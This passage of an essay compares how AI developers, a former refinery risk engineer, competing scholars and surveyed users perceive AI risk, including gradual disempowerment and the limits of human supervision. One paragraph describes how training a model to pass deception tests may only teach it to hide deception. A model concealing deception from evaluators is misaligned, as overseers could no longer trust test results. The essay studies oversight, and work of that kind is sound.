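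The interviews can't show that these developers were unaware of social harm. Someone asked about a product's risks will talk about the product, and Lee and colleagues say the developers may have known about the wider harms. IBM also had an ethics board, so a developer could assume that other people were considering the effects on jobs. The developers all came from one company and had already worked on reducing risks, which probably made them more careful than most. Nobody asked outsiders to rank the same risks of the same products.

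Even so, eleven developers prioritised some risks because of regulation, such as European privacy law. Like GM's engineers with leaded petrol, they noticed a harm to the public more readily once it could cause problems for their product.

People's professions and institutions can narrow their attention, as commercial pressure does. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) draw on 14 people's descriptions of their work on AI systems that help combat human trafficking. These people came from police work, business, research and survivor support. They broadly shared a cause, but the paper argues that their professions and institutions still shaped which problems they saw as ethical ones. For instance, an investigator may want every possible sign of trafficking in the data, although some of those signs also appear in advertisements by people who sell sex by choice. Someone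 who protects survivors may think first of the people the system wrongly flags.

### A refinery engineer looks at AI research

An engineer from outside an industry may notice things that insiders no longer find strange. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor compares AI companies with a refinery. The engineer estimates that a well-run American refinery will routinely accept a single hazard with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person in a year. Managers have to reduce any hazard much worse than that or, in an extreme case, shut the plant.

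In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, for the chance of human extinction or something comparable. The engineer contrasts this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have decided during the Second World War to abandon the atomic bomb if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded 3 in a million. The survey's lower figure of 5% is about 17,000 times Compton's limit.

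The engineer admits that this comparison needs care, because 5% is a guess about a whole field over many years and leaves out any benefits. Spread evenly over 50 years, it would give each person about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year. This is only ten times the refinery's limit, but a refinery accident would kill a few workers, whereas here everyone would die together. The refinery's figures also come from decades of records of valve failures. Nobody has such records for superhuman AI, so the 5% figure is far less informative than it looks on a chart.

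Engineers distinguish between evident and hidden failures. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not notice a flat spare until it is needed. Developers sometimes test whether a model will deceive them when it has a motive to. If they then train the model to pass the test, it may become honest, or it may become better at hiding its deception. In the second case, they have turned an evident failure into a hidden one, and their test results will look better. People close to the work are the most likely to see those results and so to be reassured by them.

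Mature industries also estimate the risk that remains after precautions, and the engineer knew of no major AI company that had published such a figure. The criticism is fair, and it comes from someone who knows how other industries work. However, the essay appears on the website of an organisation that wants to stop the research, and an employer can influence a critic's judgement as well as a defender's. Refineries were also not always as strict as the comparison implies. The engineer says in a footnote that companies will try almost anything to avoid a shutdown, often including motivated reasoning.

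### Sudden loss of control and slow loss of influence

Most warnings from frontier companies concern harm that would come quickly. The July signatories feared that automated research would accelerate beyond human control, and Hubinger and Nanda spoke of extinction. The signatories did not mention jobs, inequality or people's growing dependence on machines, but their statement was about the pace of research, so the omission does not show that they ignore slow harm. Some insiders do discuss slower harms. In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within one to five years. He has since argued that people will need purpose and independence as well as money.

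*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the fullest argument about slow harm. Its premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes able to fill more of these roles, each organisation has a reason to use it, and any that refuse may lose to rivals that adopt it. The organisations then depend less on people and have less reason to listen to them.

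Suppose a government gets half of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would quickly force it to negotiate. If automation cuts that share to 5%, the same strike would cost it little revenue, and voters' other powers may weaken too. Companies made rich by automation can also use their money to influence law and culture. None of this requires an AI system to rebel or anyone to make a decision that looks unreasonable at the time.

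The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and adopting those products, which is usually the slowest step. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. People also decide how much power to give an AI system, and they can limit its permissions, monitor it, audit it and switch it off. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect more and more human work to consist of instructing and supervising machines. They worry about inequality and concentrated power, but see these as problems that societies can handle with ordinary politics and regulation.

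They can use these premises to answer Kulveit and colleagues that slow adoption gives institutions time to respond, and that a business loses money if it can't control its own machines. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that slowness is part of the danger, because a slow change never reaches a moment at which people would object. Their argument would still hold if the change took fifty years, as long as competition kept pushing in the same direction.

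The disagreement is largely about whether human supervision remains meaningful. A supervisor who spends 30 seconds on each decision can check about 1,000 in a long working day. If the system makes 10,000 decisions, that leaves three seconds for each, and a person who approves them at that speed is only formally in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that supervisors can check samples and use better tools. That works if the tools are reliable, which many of IBM's developers doubted.

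The IBM interviews offer some support to both sides. Fifteen developers had restricted how freely their agents could adapt, and others had limited the tools an agent could use or required a person's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to want this kind of control. But the same limits made the agents less useful, so a firm has a reason to relax them whenever it trusts its model more. One developer already cared less about a particular error because he believed that newer, larger models had stopped making it. He may have been responding to a real drop in the hazard, but if he had not measured it, he may only have got used to the hazard.

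Frontier researchers and product engineers both seem poorly placed to notice gradual disempowerment. The researchers watch for a sudden loss of control, and the engineers look for faults in one product. Neither job would reveal a harm that comes from thousands of products that each work as intended.

### Worried users

Users might notice such a harm because they live with all the products at once. Yet they are using AI more while still saying that it worries them. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, about twice the share two years earlier, while about half remained more concerned than excited about AI over the same period.

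These figures do not show hypocrisy. If 34% use a product and 50% are worried, the two groups could be entirely different people. Many people probably belong to both, and they may have sensible reasons. Their employer may require them to use AI, or they may see that if they alone gave it up, they would lose its benefits without changing society. People who worry about traffic fumes drive to work for similar reasons.

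The worry has not faded, so this is not normalisation of danger in the usual sense either. But people may act as if they are used to the danger, and a survey of attitudes could miss that. Someone may tell a pollster that AI is dangerous and, the same afternoon, let an agent send emails without reading them because the last hundred were fine. A better test would follow the same users over time and record how often they check an agent's work and how often the agent makes mistakes. If the checking fell faster than the mistakes did, the users would be getting used to the danger, even if they still said they feared it.
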